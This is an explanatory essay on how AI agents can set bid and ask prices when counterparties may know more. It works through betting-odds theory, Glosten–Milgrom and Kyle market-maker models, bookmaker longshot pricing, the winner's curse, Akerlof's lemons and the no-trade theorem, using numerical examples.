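# How AI agents should quote probabilities when counterparties may be better informed or strategic

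## What changes when a stated probability is also an offer to trade?

If an AI agent gives an event a 70% chance and is willing to bet at those odds, it is making an offer as well as a forecast. The people keenest to accept the offer may know something the agent does not. Economists have long studied this problem in dealers, who buy at one price and sell at a higher one, partly to cover what they lose to better-informed customers. Their work builds on an older idea, that a probability is a kind of price.

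### Probability as a price

A ticket is a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A ticket on rain tomorrow is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0, or 80 cents, to an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.8. Similarly, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* values a £1 bet on rain at £x for someone whose degree of belief in rain is x. The agent expects to gain 10 cents by buying the ticket at 70 cents or selling it at 90 cents, and at 80 cents it has no reason to prefer either side.

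In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently reversed this calculation, using the price to measure the belief. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, your degree of belief in an event is the one price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens. For a prize of any size, *De Finetti on Uncertainty* gives the rule p = P/S, where P is the price and S the prize. Someone equally willing to buy or sell a $25 ticket at $20 therefore has a probability of 0.8. Ramsey thought the method less artificial than it looks, since anyone who walks to the station is already betting that a train will run.

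In *The subjective theory*, Gillies imagines a psychologist who asks a Mr B to name his price for a bet and only afterwards decides whether Mr B will buy or sell it. Mr B would name a low price if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Because he doesn't know, he does best to name his honest figure. Gillies compares him to a stock-market dealer whom a customer asks for the value of BP shares without revealing whether she wants to buy or sell, but concedes that real dealers quote two prices.

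Betting prices also give an agent a reason to obey the laws of probability. An agent that would pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 50 cents for a ticket on no rain can end up spending $1.10 on a pair of tickets that returns exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of trades with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against an agent whose prices follow the laws of probability. But following them protects the agent only from losses that are certain whatever the weather does, not from a counterparty (whoever may accept the agent's offer) who has seen a better forecast.

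### A room full of meteorologists

*Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997) borrows an example from Hartigan's textbook *Bayes Theory*. You are in a room of knowledgeable meteorologists and declare that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.95. "They all rush at you waving money." Suppose an AI agent states that probability instead, and offers to buy or sell tickets for 95 cents that pay $1 if it rains. If the meteorologists want to bet against rain, they sell tickets to the agent, which gains 5 cents on each one if it rains and loses 95 cents if it doesn't. If they have good grounds for putting the probability of rain at 0.70, the agent has paid 95 cents for a ticket worth 70.

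The figure of 0.95 may have been reasonable on the agent's evidence, but the rush to sell is further evidence. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.95 is odds of 19. If the agent judges such a rush four times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one, its odds are divided by four, to 4.75, which is a probability of about 0.83. But if the trades already bind, the revision comes too late, and the agent is holding tickets it bought at 95 cents and now values at 83.

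Morris thinks that even if the meteorologists had already shared all their objective information, we would still want to revise our opinion on seeing them so willing to bet. They would still have expertise that we lack.

Ramsey recommended bets as a measure of belief, but he warned in the same essay that proposing a bet may change the opinion being measured, much as introducing an electric charge disturbs the field being tested. In a footnote added in 1964 to his 1937 essay, de Finetti called it a shortcoming of his definition that the people accepting the bets might have better information, or might even know the outcome. He wrote that this would lead to game theory, the study of choices that depend on what other people choose. Émile Borel had already made the point about poker in 1924. An opponent's large bet suggests a good hand, so seeing the bet changes a player's judgement about the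 hand being bet on.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, distinguish two forms of the problem that matter to an agent that trades. Someone may offer the agent a bet or accept one the agent has offered, and either event can be a sign that the other side knows more. One reply to the first case, which they take from Bradley and Leitgeb, is that it does no harm to the price theory, because the agent changes its mind when it hears the offer and the price it will accept matches its new probability. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the bet was supposed to reveal the opinion the agent held before the offer.

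Another of their cases is more troubling for an agent that posts prices. A bookmaker proposes a bet on condition that you agree to take either side, and tells you which side you have only after you accept. His proposal gives you no reason to raise or lower your probability, but you would still be unwise to trade at that probability, because he will pick the side that suits him. This is Mr B's situation, except that the person in the psychologist's role now knows something about the event. Letting the other party choose the side gave Mr B a reason to state his price honestly, but it also lets a better-informed party exploit that price.

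### Two prices instead of one

Working traders quote two prices, one for buying and one for selling. Kythe, a programmer in finance, explains the habit in a guest post called *Making Markets*. Asked about a coin toss, a trader might answer "40 at 60", offering to pay $40 for a contract worth $100 on heads or to sell the same contract for $60. On a $1 ticket, the bid (the price at which the trader will buy) is 0.40, the ask (the price at which the trader will sell) is 0.60, and the spread between them is 0.20. The trader would rather not bet at any price between the bid and the ask.

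The main reason for the gap is adverse selection, which means that an offer tends to attract more takers when it is bad for whoever made it. Informed traders trade because they know more about the event, while uninformed traders have other reasons. The organiser of an outdoor fair may buy rain tickets as insurance, and a retiree may sell shares because she needs the cash. Suppose a dealer charges 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. The dealer gains ten cents on average when the buyer is uninformed, but loses 40 cents when the buyer has already seen the coin land heads. Dealers stay in business when their gains from uninformed customers cover their losses to informed ones. Uninformed customers accept this because they can trade immediately instead of waiting for someone with the opposite need.

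Kythe's starting rule for the width of a quote is to set each price at the probability you would give if someone you were talking to thought you were wrong and wanted to bet against you. The resulting width varies a great deal with who the other person is, even among questions on which Kythe's own estimate is 50%. The two prices can be close together for a coin flip generated by a public website, or for whether the 12,345th digit of pi is even, unless the other person may look the digit up before deciding. On whether the full name of Estonia's head of state has an even number of letters, Kythe would widen the quote for a European and would quote an Estonian "0 at 100", which is a refusal to trade.

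In *Probability, uncertainty, and markets*, Ben Kuhn distinguishes "internal" probabilities, which a reasoner holds privately, from "actionable" ones, on which it would be willing to bet. Suppose an agent offers to trade at prices a hundredth of a cent either side of its internal probability that aliens exist. If other traders are better informed, most of those who accept will be on the correct side of the bet. Kuhn concludes that even someone with a well-judged internal probability can sensibly decline to name a single number.

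Adverse selection is one of several reasons the buying and selling prices can differ. Kythe also mentions the risk that the other party never pays, the dislike of large losses, and the cost of tying up money until the event is settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person's two prices may differ because the underlying belief is too imprecise for one number. A reader who sees only a spread of 0.20 can't tell which of these produced it.

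### Forecasts that nobody can pick over

De Finetti eventually stopped using bets with a bookmaker to measure people's probabilities. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he came to think that an opponent gives people strategic reasons to state probabilities other than their own. In his later work he preferred a scoring rule, a formula that pays or penalises a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. A neutral judge applies the formula to every forecast, so no opponent chooses which forecasts to bet on.

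The difference exists even for a forecaster with an excellent record. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* describes a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time in the long run. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.30 on each of a hundred days, and it rains on thirty of them. The agent is perfectly calibrated, and a neutral judge will give it the same score no matter who else read the forecasts.

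Suppose an agent forecasts a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. Each day the agent also offers to buy or sell, at 30 cents, one ticket that pays $1 if it rains the next day, and its counterparty always knows the next day's weather. On the 30 wet days the counterparty buys, and the agent loses 70 cents each time, or $21 in all. On the 70 dry days the counterparty sells, and the agent loses 30 cents each time, another $21. The agent loses every day even though its forecasts are calibrated, because calibration is an average over all 100 days and the counterparty chooses which side to take on each one.

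A spread reduces the agent's loss but doesn't eliminate it. With a bid of 20 cents and an ask of 40 cents, the same counterparty still takes $32. The agent would need 320 trades with uninformed customers, at an average gain of ten cents each, to recover that money. Only refusing to trade would fully protect the agent from this one counterparty.

Gillies reports that de Finetti used to have his students name betting prices on Italian football matches, and that he invited the porter to join in. The porter knew more about football than anyone else and nearly always did best. This only lowered the students' rankings, because they were just comparing forecasts, but they would have lost money if they had offered to trade with him at their own prices.

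### Where agents quote, and who is watching

AI agents can face better-informed counterparties both in markets and in bargaining. An agent betting in a market posts prices to a crowd whose members it usually cannot identify, but it can change those prices after each trade. An agent bargaining for a user faces a single counterparty, who often has inside knowledge. For example, the seller of a used van knows how often it has broken down, so a seller who quickly accepts the agent's first bid suggests that the van is worth less than the agent thought.

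The third setting is the firm offer, which its maker must honour if someone accepts it before it expires. Suppose an agent promises at noon to sell tickets that pay $1 if it rains for 40 cents each until six o'clock, and at three a new forecast puts the chance of rain at 80%. Whoever reads the forecast first can buy tickets for half what they are now worth, and the agent cannot refuse to sell.

Each setting may also have an overseer, a person or system responsible for checking the agent's conduct and beliefs. This could be a compliance officer, the user on whose behalf the agent bargains, or a monitoring program. An overseer is interested in quotes because money is at stake, which gives the agent a reason to be careful that it lacks when it only states its confidence.

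Bid and ask prices are still hard to interpret. Suppose an agent quotes 0.55 bid and 0.85 ask on whether a supplier will deliver on time. The midpoint is 0.70, but the agent's probability may be different, since it may expect customers on one side to be better informed than those on the other. The width of 0.30 might mean that the agent has little evidence about the supplier, that it suspects some of its customers work for the supplier, or that it has added a markup (a margin beyond what it needs to break even) because its customers have nowhere else to go. An overseer would want to respond differently in each case, but can't tell from the two prices alone which one applies.

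## How does a dealer set prices when some customers know more?

Informed customers are the reason for a gap between bid and ask that has the best-known formula. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) studied a specialist, the dealer who keeps trade going in a stock on the New York Stock Exchange. They assumed that the dealer has no running costs, doesn't mind risk and, because of competition, makes no profit on average. The dealer still has to quote two prices because some customers know more. In their worked example, the stock turns out to have one of two values. If those values are $1 and $0, the stock is equivalent to a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

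### The break-even bid and ask

Suppose an agent assigns probability p to an event and posts a bid and an ask for one ticket. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys a ticket at the ask or sells one at the bid. A share μ of customers are informed. For now, assume they know the outcome, so they buy if the event will happen and sell if it won't. The rest are uninformed and are equally likely to buy or sell, whatever the price. The agent knows μ (learning it from the trades is a harder problem) but can't tell which kind of customer has arrived.

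The agent breaks even on its sales if its ask equals the probability of the event given that someone has bought. If the event will happen, all the informed customers buy and so do half of the others, so the next customer buys with probability μ + (1−μ)/2, or (1+μ)/2. If the event won't happen, the only buyers are half of the uninformed, and the probability is (1−μ)/2. A purchase is therefore (1+μ)/(1−μ) times as likely when the event will happen as when it won't. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, the agent multiplies its odds by this ratio. A sale is equally strong evidence in the other direction, so the agent divides by it:

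ask odds = p/(1−p) × (1+μ)/(1−μ)

bid odds = p/(1−p) × (1−μ)/(1+μ)

If an agent's belief is 0.6 and it thinks 20% of its customers are informed, its odds are 1.5 and the ratio is 1.2/0.8, also 1.5. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives ask odds of 2.25, or a price of 2.25/3.25 = 0.692. Dividing the odds by the ratio gives bid odds of 1, or a price of 0.50. The agent should therefore buy at 50 cents and sell at 69.2 cents. The midpoint is 59.6 cents rather than 60 because multiplying and dividing the odds by the same ratio doesn't change the probability by equal amounts.

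### Who pays for the informed traders

To see that these prices break even, imagine 1,000 separate events, each with a probability of 0.6 and its own customer. About 200 of the customers are informed, and 120 of those learn that their event will happen.

| Customers | Number | Agent's average result per ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed buyers | 120 | loses 30.8 cents | −$36.92 |
| Uninformed buyers | 400 | gains 9.2 cents | +$36.92 |
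| Informed sellers | 80 | loses 50 cents | −$40.00 |
| Uninformed sellers | 400 | gains 10 cents | +$40.00 |

An agent that bought and sold at 60 cents would gain nothing on average from uninformed customers and would lose $96 to informed ones. If it bought at 58 cents and sold at 62, it would still lose $76. With a wider spread, the dealer loses less to each informed customer and makes more from each of the others, according to a passage quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022).

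### How the belief moves after each trade

When a customer buys at 69.2 cents, the agent's belief rises to 0.692, the same as the price it just charged. Glosten and Milgrom describe such a dealer as not regretting any trade it was obliged to make. Unlike the agent in the room of meteorologists, this dealer allowed for what a trade would reveal when it set its price.

The agent then applies the same formula to its new belief. After one purchase, it quotes a bid of 0.60 and an ask of 0.771. If the next customer sells, the belief goes back to 0.60, so in this model only the number of purchases minus the number of sales affects the belief.

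| Purchases minus sales | Belief | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.692 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.600 | 0.771 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.835 | 0.771 | 0.884 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 0.919 | 0.884 | 0.945 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.009 |

On average, the agent expects its belief to stay at 0.60 after the first trade. It expects the first customer to buy with probability 0.52, which would raise its belief to 0.692, and to sell with probability 0.48, which would lower it to 0.50. The weighted average is 0.52 × 0.692 + 0.48 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60.

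A trade can widen the spread. The spread is close to 4μp(1−p), which is largest at a belief of 0.5, where it equals μ. A sale at the start takes the belief to 0.5 and so widens the spread slightly. In the long run, customers who know the answer push the belief towards 0 or 1, and the spread shrinks towards zero.

Glosten and Milgrom also prove that wide spreads can't last through many trades. The variance of a ticket, which measures the uncertainty about it, is p(1−p), or 0.24 for a belief of 0.6. Each trade changes the belief, and on average the squares of these changes can't add up to more than 0.24. The square of the first change is about 0.009, so changes of that size could continue for only about 26 trades. They conclude that the average spread falls roughly with the square root of the number of trades. If the spread only covered a dealer's fixed costs, it would fall in direct proportion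 to the number of trades.

When more customers are informed, the spread starts wider but closes sooner. With μ at 0.2, if the event is going to happen, the agent's odds take 55 trades on average to rise from 1.5 to above 99. With μ at 0.1, the opening spread is about half as wide, but the same rise takes 210 trades. When μ is small, doubling it roughly doubles the spread at any given belief and cuts the number of trades needed to about a quarter. *ZeroSwap* (Nadkarni, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a study of automated dealers in cryptocurrency markets, proves that the spread shrinks exponentially fast when the value being traded jumps once and then stays fixed. Its algorithm also handles a value that keeps moving. After each trade, the algorithm widens the range of values it considers likely to allow for a possible jump, so new uncertainty replaces some of what the trades removed.

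### Informed traders who are sometimes wrong

Most informed traders have a good forecast or a tip, which can be wrong. Suppose the signal each receives is correct with probability q, which is more than one half. Lovo gives the break-even prices for this case in *Market Microstructure*. If the event will happen, an informed customer buys with probability q, and the chance that the next customer buys is μq + (1−μ)/2, which simplifies to [1 + μ(2q−1)]/2. If the event won't happen, the chance is [1 − μ(2q−1)]/2. These are the earlier expressions with μ(2q−1) in place of μ, so the pricing formulas need no other change.

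The factor 2q−1 is 0 for a signal no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one. If 40% of customers have signals that are right 75% of the time, the factor is 0.5, so the agent should use 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and quote 0.50 and 0.692 as before. If only 20% have such signals, it should use 0.1 and quote 0.551 and 0.647.

The substitution assumes that informed traders act on their signals. A trader who starts from the agent's odds of 1.5 and receives a favourable signal has odds of 1.5 × q/(1−q), and will buy only if these are higher than the ask odds. They are always higher than the break-even ask odds if some customers are uninformed, because the trader knows the signal, while the agent sees only a purchase that may have come from someone without one.

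If the quote is wider than necessary, however, weakly informed traders drop out. Someone whose signals are right 55% of the time would value the ticket at 64.7 cents after good news and 55.1 cents after bad news, so they have no reason to trade at quotes of 50 and 69.2 cents. Only traders whose signals are right more than 60% of the time would trade at those prices. An agent that sets its prices for the best-informed customer it can imagine, or adds a markup, therefore learns nothing directly from people who know a little.

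### How many informed customers a market can bear

With no informed customers, the ratio (1+μ)/(1−μ) is 1, and the bid and ask both equal the agent's belief. When half the customers are informed, an agent with a belief of 0.6 bids 0.333 and asks 0.818. When 90% are informed, it bids 0.073 and asks 0.966. When all of them are informed, the bid is 0 and the ask is 1. Nobody can gain by trading at those prices, so there is no market.

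If uninformed customers trade at any price, the market closes only in that extreme case. As the agent raises its ask towards $1, its loss to each informed buyer shrinks towards zero and its gain from each uninformed buyer grows, so some ask below $1 must break even. Assuming that uninformed customers will trade at any price is convenient but unrealistic, since the organiser of an outdoor fair won't buy rain insurance if it costs too much.

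Glosten and Milgrom therefore try a version in which the most an uninformed customer will pay is spread evenly between zero and twice the expected value. For a ticket on an event with a probability of 0.1, no uninformed customer will pay more than 20 cents. If 20% of the customers for 1,000 such tickets are informed, about 20 of them will know their event will happen and buy. At any ask up to 20 cents, these buyers cost the agent at least 80 cents each, or $16 in total. The agent can make at most $10 from the 800 uninformed customers, by charging 15 cents, which a quarter of them will pay. No ask breaks even, so the agent can't sell tickets, although it could still buy them at 5.5 cents. For an event with a probability of 0.6, the agent can break even with an ask of about 0.707, only a little higher than before.

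A closed market tends to stay closed because the dealer can no longer learn from trades. Trading can resume only when news arrives from elsewhere. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone could do better if the dealer accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others. For example, an exchange might give the dealer some monopoly power and limit the spread in return.

In *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, Whelan (2023) finds that betting markets could be fragile in this way. In his model, ordinary bettors' estimates are right on average but individually off by up to six percentage points, and handling each bet costs the bookmaker 2% of the stake. If insiders place 2.5% of the bets, the bookmaker can profit only on contests where the favourite has more than a 67% chance of winning. If they place 5%, the favourite needs more than an 85% chance, and at higher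 shares the bookmaker loses money on every contest. Even a monopolist would lose money, because bettors with sensible beliefs refuse bad odds.

### What else the formula takes for granted

The calculation treats uninformed customers as equally likely to buy and to sell. If the event is a victory for a popular team, many of them will be fans who want to buy. Suppose three quarters of the uninformed buy and one quarter sell, with the belief still 0.6 and 20% of customers informed. A purchase is weaker evidence that the team will win, because fans would have bought anyway, so the break-even ask falls to 0.667. A sale is stronger evidence that the team will lose, so the bid falls to 0.429. An agent that kept its bid at 0.50 would lose money on average on each sale to it.

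The formula also treats each informed trader's signal as separate evidence. This makes no difference when informed traders all know the outcome, but it matters a great deal when they can be wrong. Suppose they have all read the same forecast, which is right three times in four. A favourable forecast justifies raising the odds from 1.5 to at most 4.5, or a belief of 0.818. If the agent counts every purchase as new evidence, a run of buyers who read that forecast will push its price towards $1.

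Traders in the model also care only about the current ticket, so the formula doesn't cover someone who buys to raise the agent's belief and then profit from it. The agent in the model can also change its quotes after every trade, which the maker of a firm offer can't do.

Real dealers also have costs. If each trade costs the agent two cents, the break-even ask rises by two cents and the bid falls by two. Glosten and Milgrom point out that when the spread comes only from informed trading, a purchase reveals new information about the asset's value, so the price has no tendency to fall back afterwards. When the spread covers costs or provides a profit, prices bounce between bid and ask, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall. Competition keeps the profit down in the model because a rival can undercut any dealer who charges more than the break-even ask, but an agent with no rivals doesn't face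 that pressure.

The model's dealer also doesn't care how many tickets it already holds. Lovo shows that a dealer who dislikes risk sets both prices lower the more of the asset it owns, to discourage further sellers and attract buyers. Its quotes can therefore fall even when its opinion of the asset hasn't changed.

### When customers choose how much to trade

Limiting everyone to one ticket leaves out the evidence in trade size. A customer who wants 500 tickets may have a better reason to buy than one who wants a single ticket. Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*, show that trade size affects prices because it changes what people think the asset is worth. An agent that offers 500 tickets at its one-ticket ask does not account for that evidence in its price.

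The standard model of order size comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. One insider knows what a share is worth and chooses how many to buy or sell. Other people, whom Kyle calls noise traders, buy or sell a random number at the same time. Dealers see only the combined order and then set one price for all of it, so there is no bid and ask. Kyle assumes that the share's value and the amount of noise trading both follow bell curves, and finds an equilibrium in which the price moves in a straight line with the combined order:

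price = starting price + λ × combined order

Here λ is the amount by which each extra share moves the price. Buying x shares raises the price by λx on average, so if a share is worth v and the starting price is P, the insider's expected profit is (v − P − λx) × x. This is largest when x = (v − P)/(2λ), which on average closes half the gap between the starting price and the true value. The dealers know that an insider would trade like this, and competition makes them set the price equal to the share's expected value given the combined order. Both conditions hold when λ = σ_v/(2σ_u), where σ_v is the standard deviation of the share's value and σ_u is the standard deviation of noise trading.

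Suppose the starting price is $50, the value has a standard deviation of $4, and noise trading has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ is $0.002, so a combined order for 1,000 shares raises the price by $2. An insider who knows that the share is worth $54 buys 1,000 shares, pays $52 on average, and expects to make $2,000. If the standard deviation of noise trading doubles, λ halves. The insider then buys 2,000 shares, still pays $52 on average, and expects to make $4,000. The insider can trade more without moving the price further because the extra noise trading provides what Kyle calls camouflage.

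After this single round, the price reflects half of the insider's information, meaning that the remaining variance of the share's value is half what it was. When there are many rounds, the insider spreads the trades out, and by the end of trading the price has gradually come to reflect everything the insider knew. Glosten and Milgrom's informed customers don't choose how to spread their trades, since each trades a single unit whenever the price is favourable.

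As in Kyle's model, an agent that sells tickets should offer a worse price as the order gets bigger, and the price should worsen faster when there is little uninformed trading to hide informed orders. The exact value of λ doesn't carry over, because Kyle assumes a bell curve and a ticket can only be worth $0 or $1.

### Why long shots cost proportionally more

Bookmakers sell tickets on several outcomes at once and usually don't buy any back. They tend to charge more, relative to the real chance of winning, for tickets on long shots, the competitors least likely to win. Whelan found that in 84,230 European soccer matches, the tenth of bets with the lowest chances of winning lost 17% of the money staked, while the tenth with the highest chances lost 2%. In 58,112 tennis matches, the figures were 23% and 3%.

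The break-even ask already has this property. With an informed share of 0.2, the ask for an event with a probability of 0.02 is 2.97 cents, about 49% above the ticket's expected value. The ask is 15% above expected value at a probability of 0.6, and less than 1% above at 0.98. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2005) prove the same in *Parimutuel versus Fixed-Odds Markets* for competing bookmakers who must break even on each horse separately. The ask odds are a fixed multiple of the prior odds, which raises the price by the largest percentage when the probability is small.

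Hyun Song Shin's earlier paper, *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders* (1991), studied a bookmaker without direct competitors. It derived a square-root rule, in which the ratio between two ticket prices is the square root of the ratio between the probabilities. If one team has a 98% chance and the other 2%, the favourite is 49 times as likely to win but its ticket costs only seven times as much. Whelan shows that the share of insiders does not affect the price ratio, although economists have often cited the rule as a bookmaker's defence against insiders. The rule comes from Shin's assumption that ordinary bettors' probability estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so many will overpay for a long shot.

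Insiders do affect relative prices in the model Shin published in 1992, which Whelan (2024) sets out in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*. Insiders place a share μ of the money, all of it on the winner. The rest of the money goes to each competitor in proportion to its real chance, whatever the price. Would-be bookmakers bid for a monopoly licence by promising to keep the total of their ticket prices low, and the winner then divides that total among the competitors so as to pay out as little as possible. For a competitor with probability p, the average payout is [μp + (1−μ)p²] divided by the ticket price. The division that makes total payouts smallest sets each price in proportion to the square root of μp + (1−μ)p². Bidding for the licence removes the profit, which gives:

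price = S × √(μp + (1−μ)p²)

where S is the sum of the square roots for all the competitors.

In a contest between a 2% long shot and a 98% favourite, with insiders placing 2% of the money, the square roots are 0.0281 and 0.9802, so S is 1.0083. The long shot's ticket costs 2.84 cents and the favourite's costs 98.84 cents. The bookmaker has added 0.84 cents to each ticket's expected value, a markup of 42% on the long shot and less than 1% on the favourite. Out of every $10,000 staked, insiders put in $200 and get back $339 on average, and the other bettors lose the $139 difference.

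Morris explains Shin's result by saying that a willingness to bet on an unlikely event conveys more information than a willingness to bet on a likely one. In this example, ordinary bettors put 1.96% of all the money on the long shot whether or not it will win. If it will win, insiders add 2%, so a dollar staked on it is about twice as likely to turn up when it will win as when it won't. Ordinary bettors put so much on the favourite that a dollar staked on it is only 1.02 times as likely to turn up when it will win as when it won't.

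Shin's bookmaker undercharges for the long shot, whose ticket would have to cost 3.96 cents to break even on its own. The bookmaker recovers the loss from people who back the favourite. This works only if no rival can sell tickets on the favourite more cheaply, so Ottaviani and Sørensen's competing bookmakers can't do it.

*Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims* (Shin, 1993) uses bookmakers' prices to estimate how much of the money came from insiders. Whelan argues that the method mostly measures the bookmaker's margin, because it assumes that the bookmaker makes no profit and so attributes high prices to insiders. Suppose two teams are evenly matched, there are no insiders, and the two tickets together cost $1.05. The method would estimate that insiders placed 5% of the money. In the soccer data, its estimates have a correlation of 0.99 with the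 amount by which the ticket prices add up to more than $1.

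## When should an agent treat a willing counterparty as a reason not to trade?

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a dealer loses money to informed customers and makes it back from uninformed ones. An agent bargaining with a single well-informed counterparty has no one else to make it back from, so it can lose money on average when the counterparty accepts, even at a price that looks like a bargain to the agent.

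### The company game

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, studied this problem with an exercise. You want to buy a company whose value depends on an oil exploration project. The company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and it is worth 50% more to you than to them. Only the owners know how the exploration turned out. You make one bid, and they accept if it is at least what the company is worth to them.

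Most people reason that the company is worth $50 to its owners on average, and so $75 to the buyer, which makes $60 look like a good bid. But the owners accept $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. Those companies are worth $30 to their owners on average, and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15. Any successful bid of b buys a company worth b/2 on average to its owners and 0.75b to the buyer. The owners accept with probability b/100, so the buyer's expected profit is:

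(b/100) × (0.75b − b) = −b²/400

This is −$9 for a bid of $60 and negative for every bid above zero. The buyer should not bid, even though almost every possible company is worth more to the buyer than to its owners. The $75 estimate was correct for companies in general, but too high for those whose owners would sell at $60.

Bidding can be profitable with different numbers. If the company were worth k times as much to the buyer as to its owners, a successful bid of b would buy something worth kb/2 on average, so the buyer could expect a profit only if k were more than 2. A higher minimum value can also make bidding profitable. If the company is worth between $50 and $100 to its owners and 1.5 times as much to the buyer, a bid of $100 always succeeds and buys something worth $112.50 on average.

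*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988), a review of the early evidence, reports that more than 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made a positive bid, and that most bid between $50 and $75. Paying them according to their results made little difference. Later researchers had 69 business students play the game 20 times and showed them the company's value and their own profit or loss after each round. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose slightly in the last few rounds.

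### Winning as bad news

Economists call the buyer's loss in this game a winner's curse, a term from auctions. In 1971, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so badly. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every company, and each company's estimate of that value is right on average. Some estimates will still be too high, and the company with the highest one will tend to win. It can lose money even if it bids somewhat less than its estimate. The engineers wrote that a company might be comfortable beating two or three rivals but should be very worried if it beats 50.

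Thaler describes an experiment in which students bid for jars worth $8 each, filled with coins and paper clips. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The winner's curse can therefore occur even when a group underestimates the prize on average, because the highest bid sets the price.

An agent dealing with one seller at a time can face a similar problem, because other buyers may already have refused the asset. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (Akkar, 2025) studies a seller who visits buyers in random order until one accepts, without revealing how many have refused. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing, and each buyer has a signal that is right three times in four. If there is only one buyer, a favourable signal makes the asset worth 75 cents. Now suppose there are five possible buyers, and the other four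 buy whenever their signals are favourable. Buyers refuse a bad asset more often, so its seller is more likely to reach any given buyer. A buyer with a favourable signal should therefore value the asset at only 57 cents. With a very large number of buyers, the value falls to 50 cents, the same as if the buyer had no signal.

Akkar shows that adding buyers eventually makes this kind of market less efficient, unless some buyers can receive arbitrarily strong good news. Giving buyers better information can also do harm. If a buyer who would have refused now sees something encouraging and accepts, the purchase may be a mistake, because the buyer still doesn't know how many others refused.

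### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that the arithmetic of the company game can prevent all trade in a market. In his example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times that. At a price of p, only owners of cars with a quality of p or less will sell. These cars have an average quality of p/2 and are worth an average of 0.75p to buyers, so nobody buys at any price. If owners knew as little as buyers, every car would have an expected quality of 1, and cars could sell for between 1 and 1.5.

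The collapse can start with a price that reflects the average car. The owners of the best cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality on offer falls. Buyers then pay less, which drives out the owners of the next-best cars, and so on.

The same thing can happen to a seller. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium, the people who keep buying are those most certain they will need treatment. The insurer's cost per customer therefore rises with the premium, and there may be no premium that covers it. An agent that sells tickets to people who know their own risks has the same difficulty finding a safe ask.

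### When information is the only reason to trade

In the company game, the owners' information prevents a sale even though the buyer has a good reason to want the company. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked what happens when traders have no reason to trade except their information. They assumed that the traders have already made every exchange that could benefit them all, including insurance, and that each then receives private news. The traders don't enjoy risk, and they agree on how to interpret the news, meaning how likely each piece of it would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not.

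Milgrom and Stokey proved that news cannot lead to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading if everyone's willingness to trade is common knowledge. That is, everyone knows that everyone is willing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The usual summary of this no-trade theorem assumes that the traders began with the same probabilities (a common prior). In the original version, they can begin with different probabilities for the event, because they have already made any bets that those differences would support.

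To prove this, suppose the news did produce a trade that benefited everyone. Before the news, the traders could have agreed to make that trade whenever such news arrived, and they would all have expected to gain. But they had already made every agreement of that kind.

Milgrom and Stokey show how much reasoning this takes with an example that can be restated as the sale of a ticket for 50 cents. One of five situations holds, and each trader has only partial information about which.

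| Situation | Chance of the situation | Probability of the event | What the buyer learns | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the truth is situation 3. The buyer knows it is 3 or 4, so they give the event a probability of two thirds. The seller knows it is 2 or 3, so they give it a probability of one third. Both want to trade at 50 cents. The buyer might check whether the seller's willingness is bad news and conclude that it isn't, because a seller who looked only at their own information would sell in both situation 3 and situation 4.

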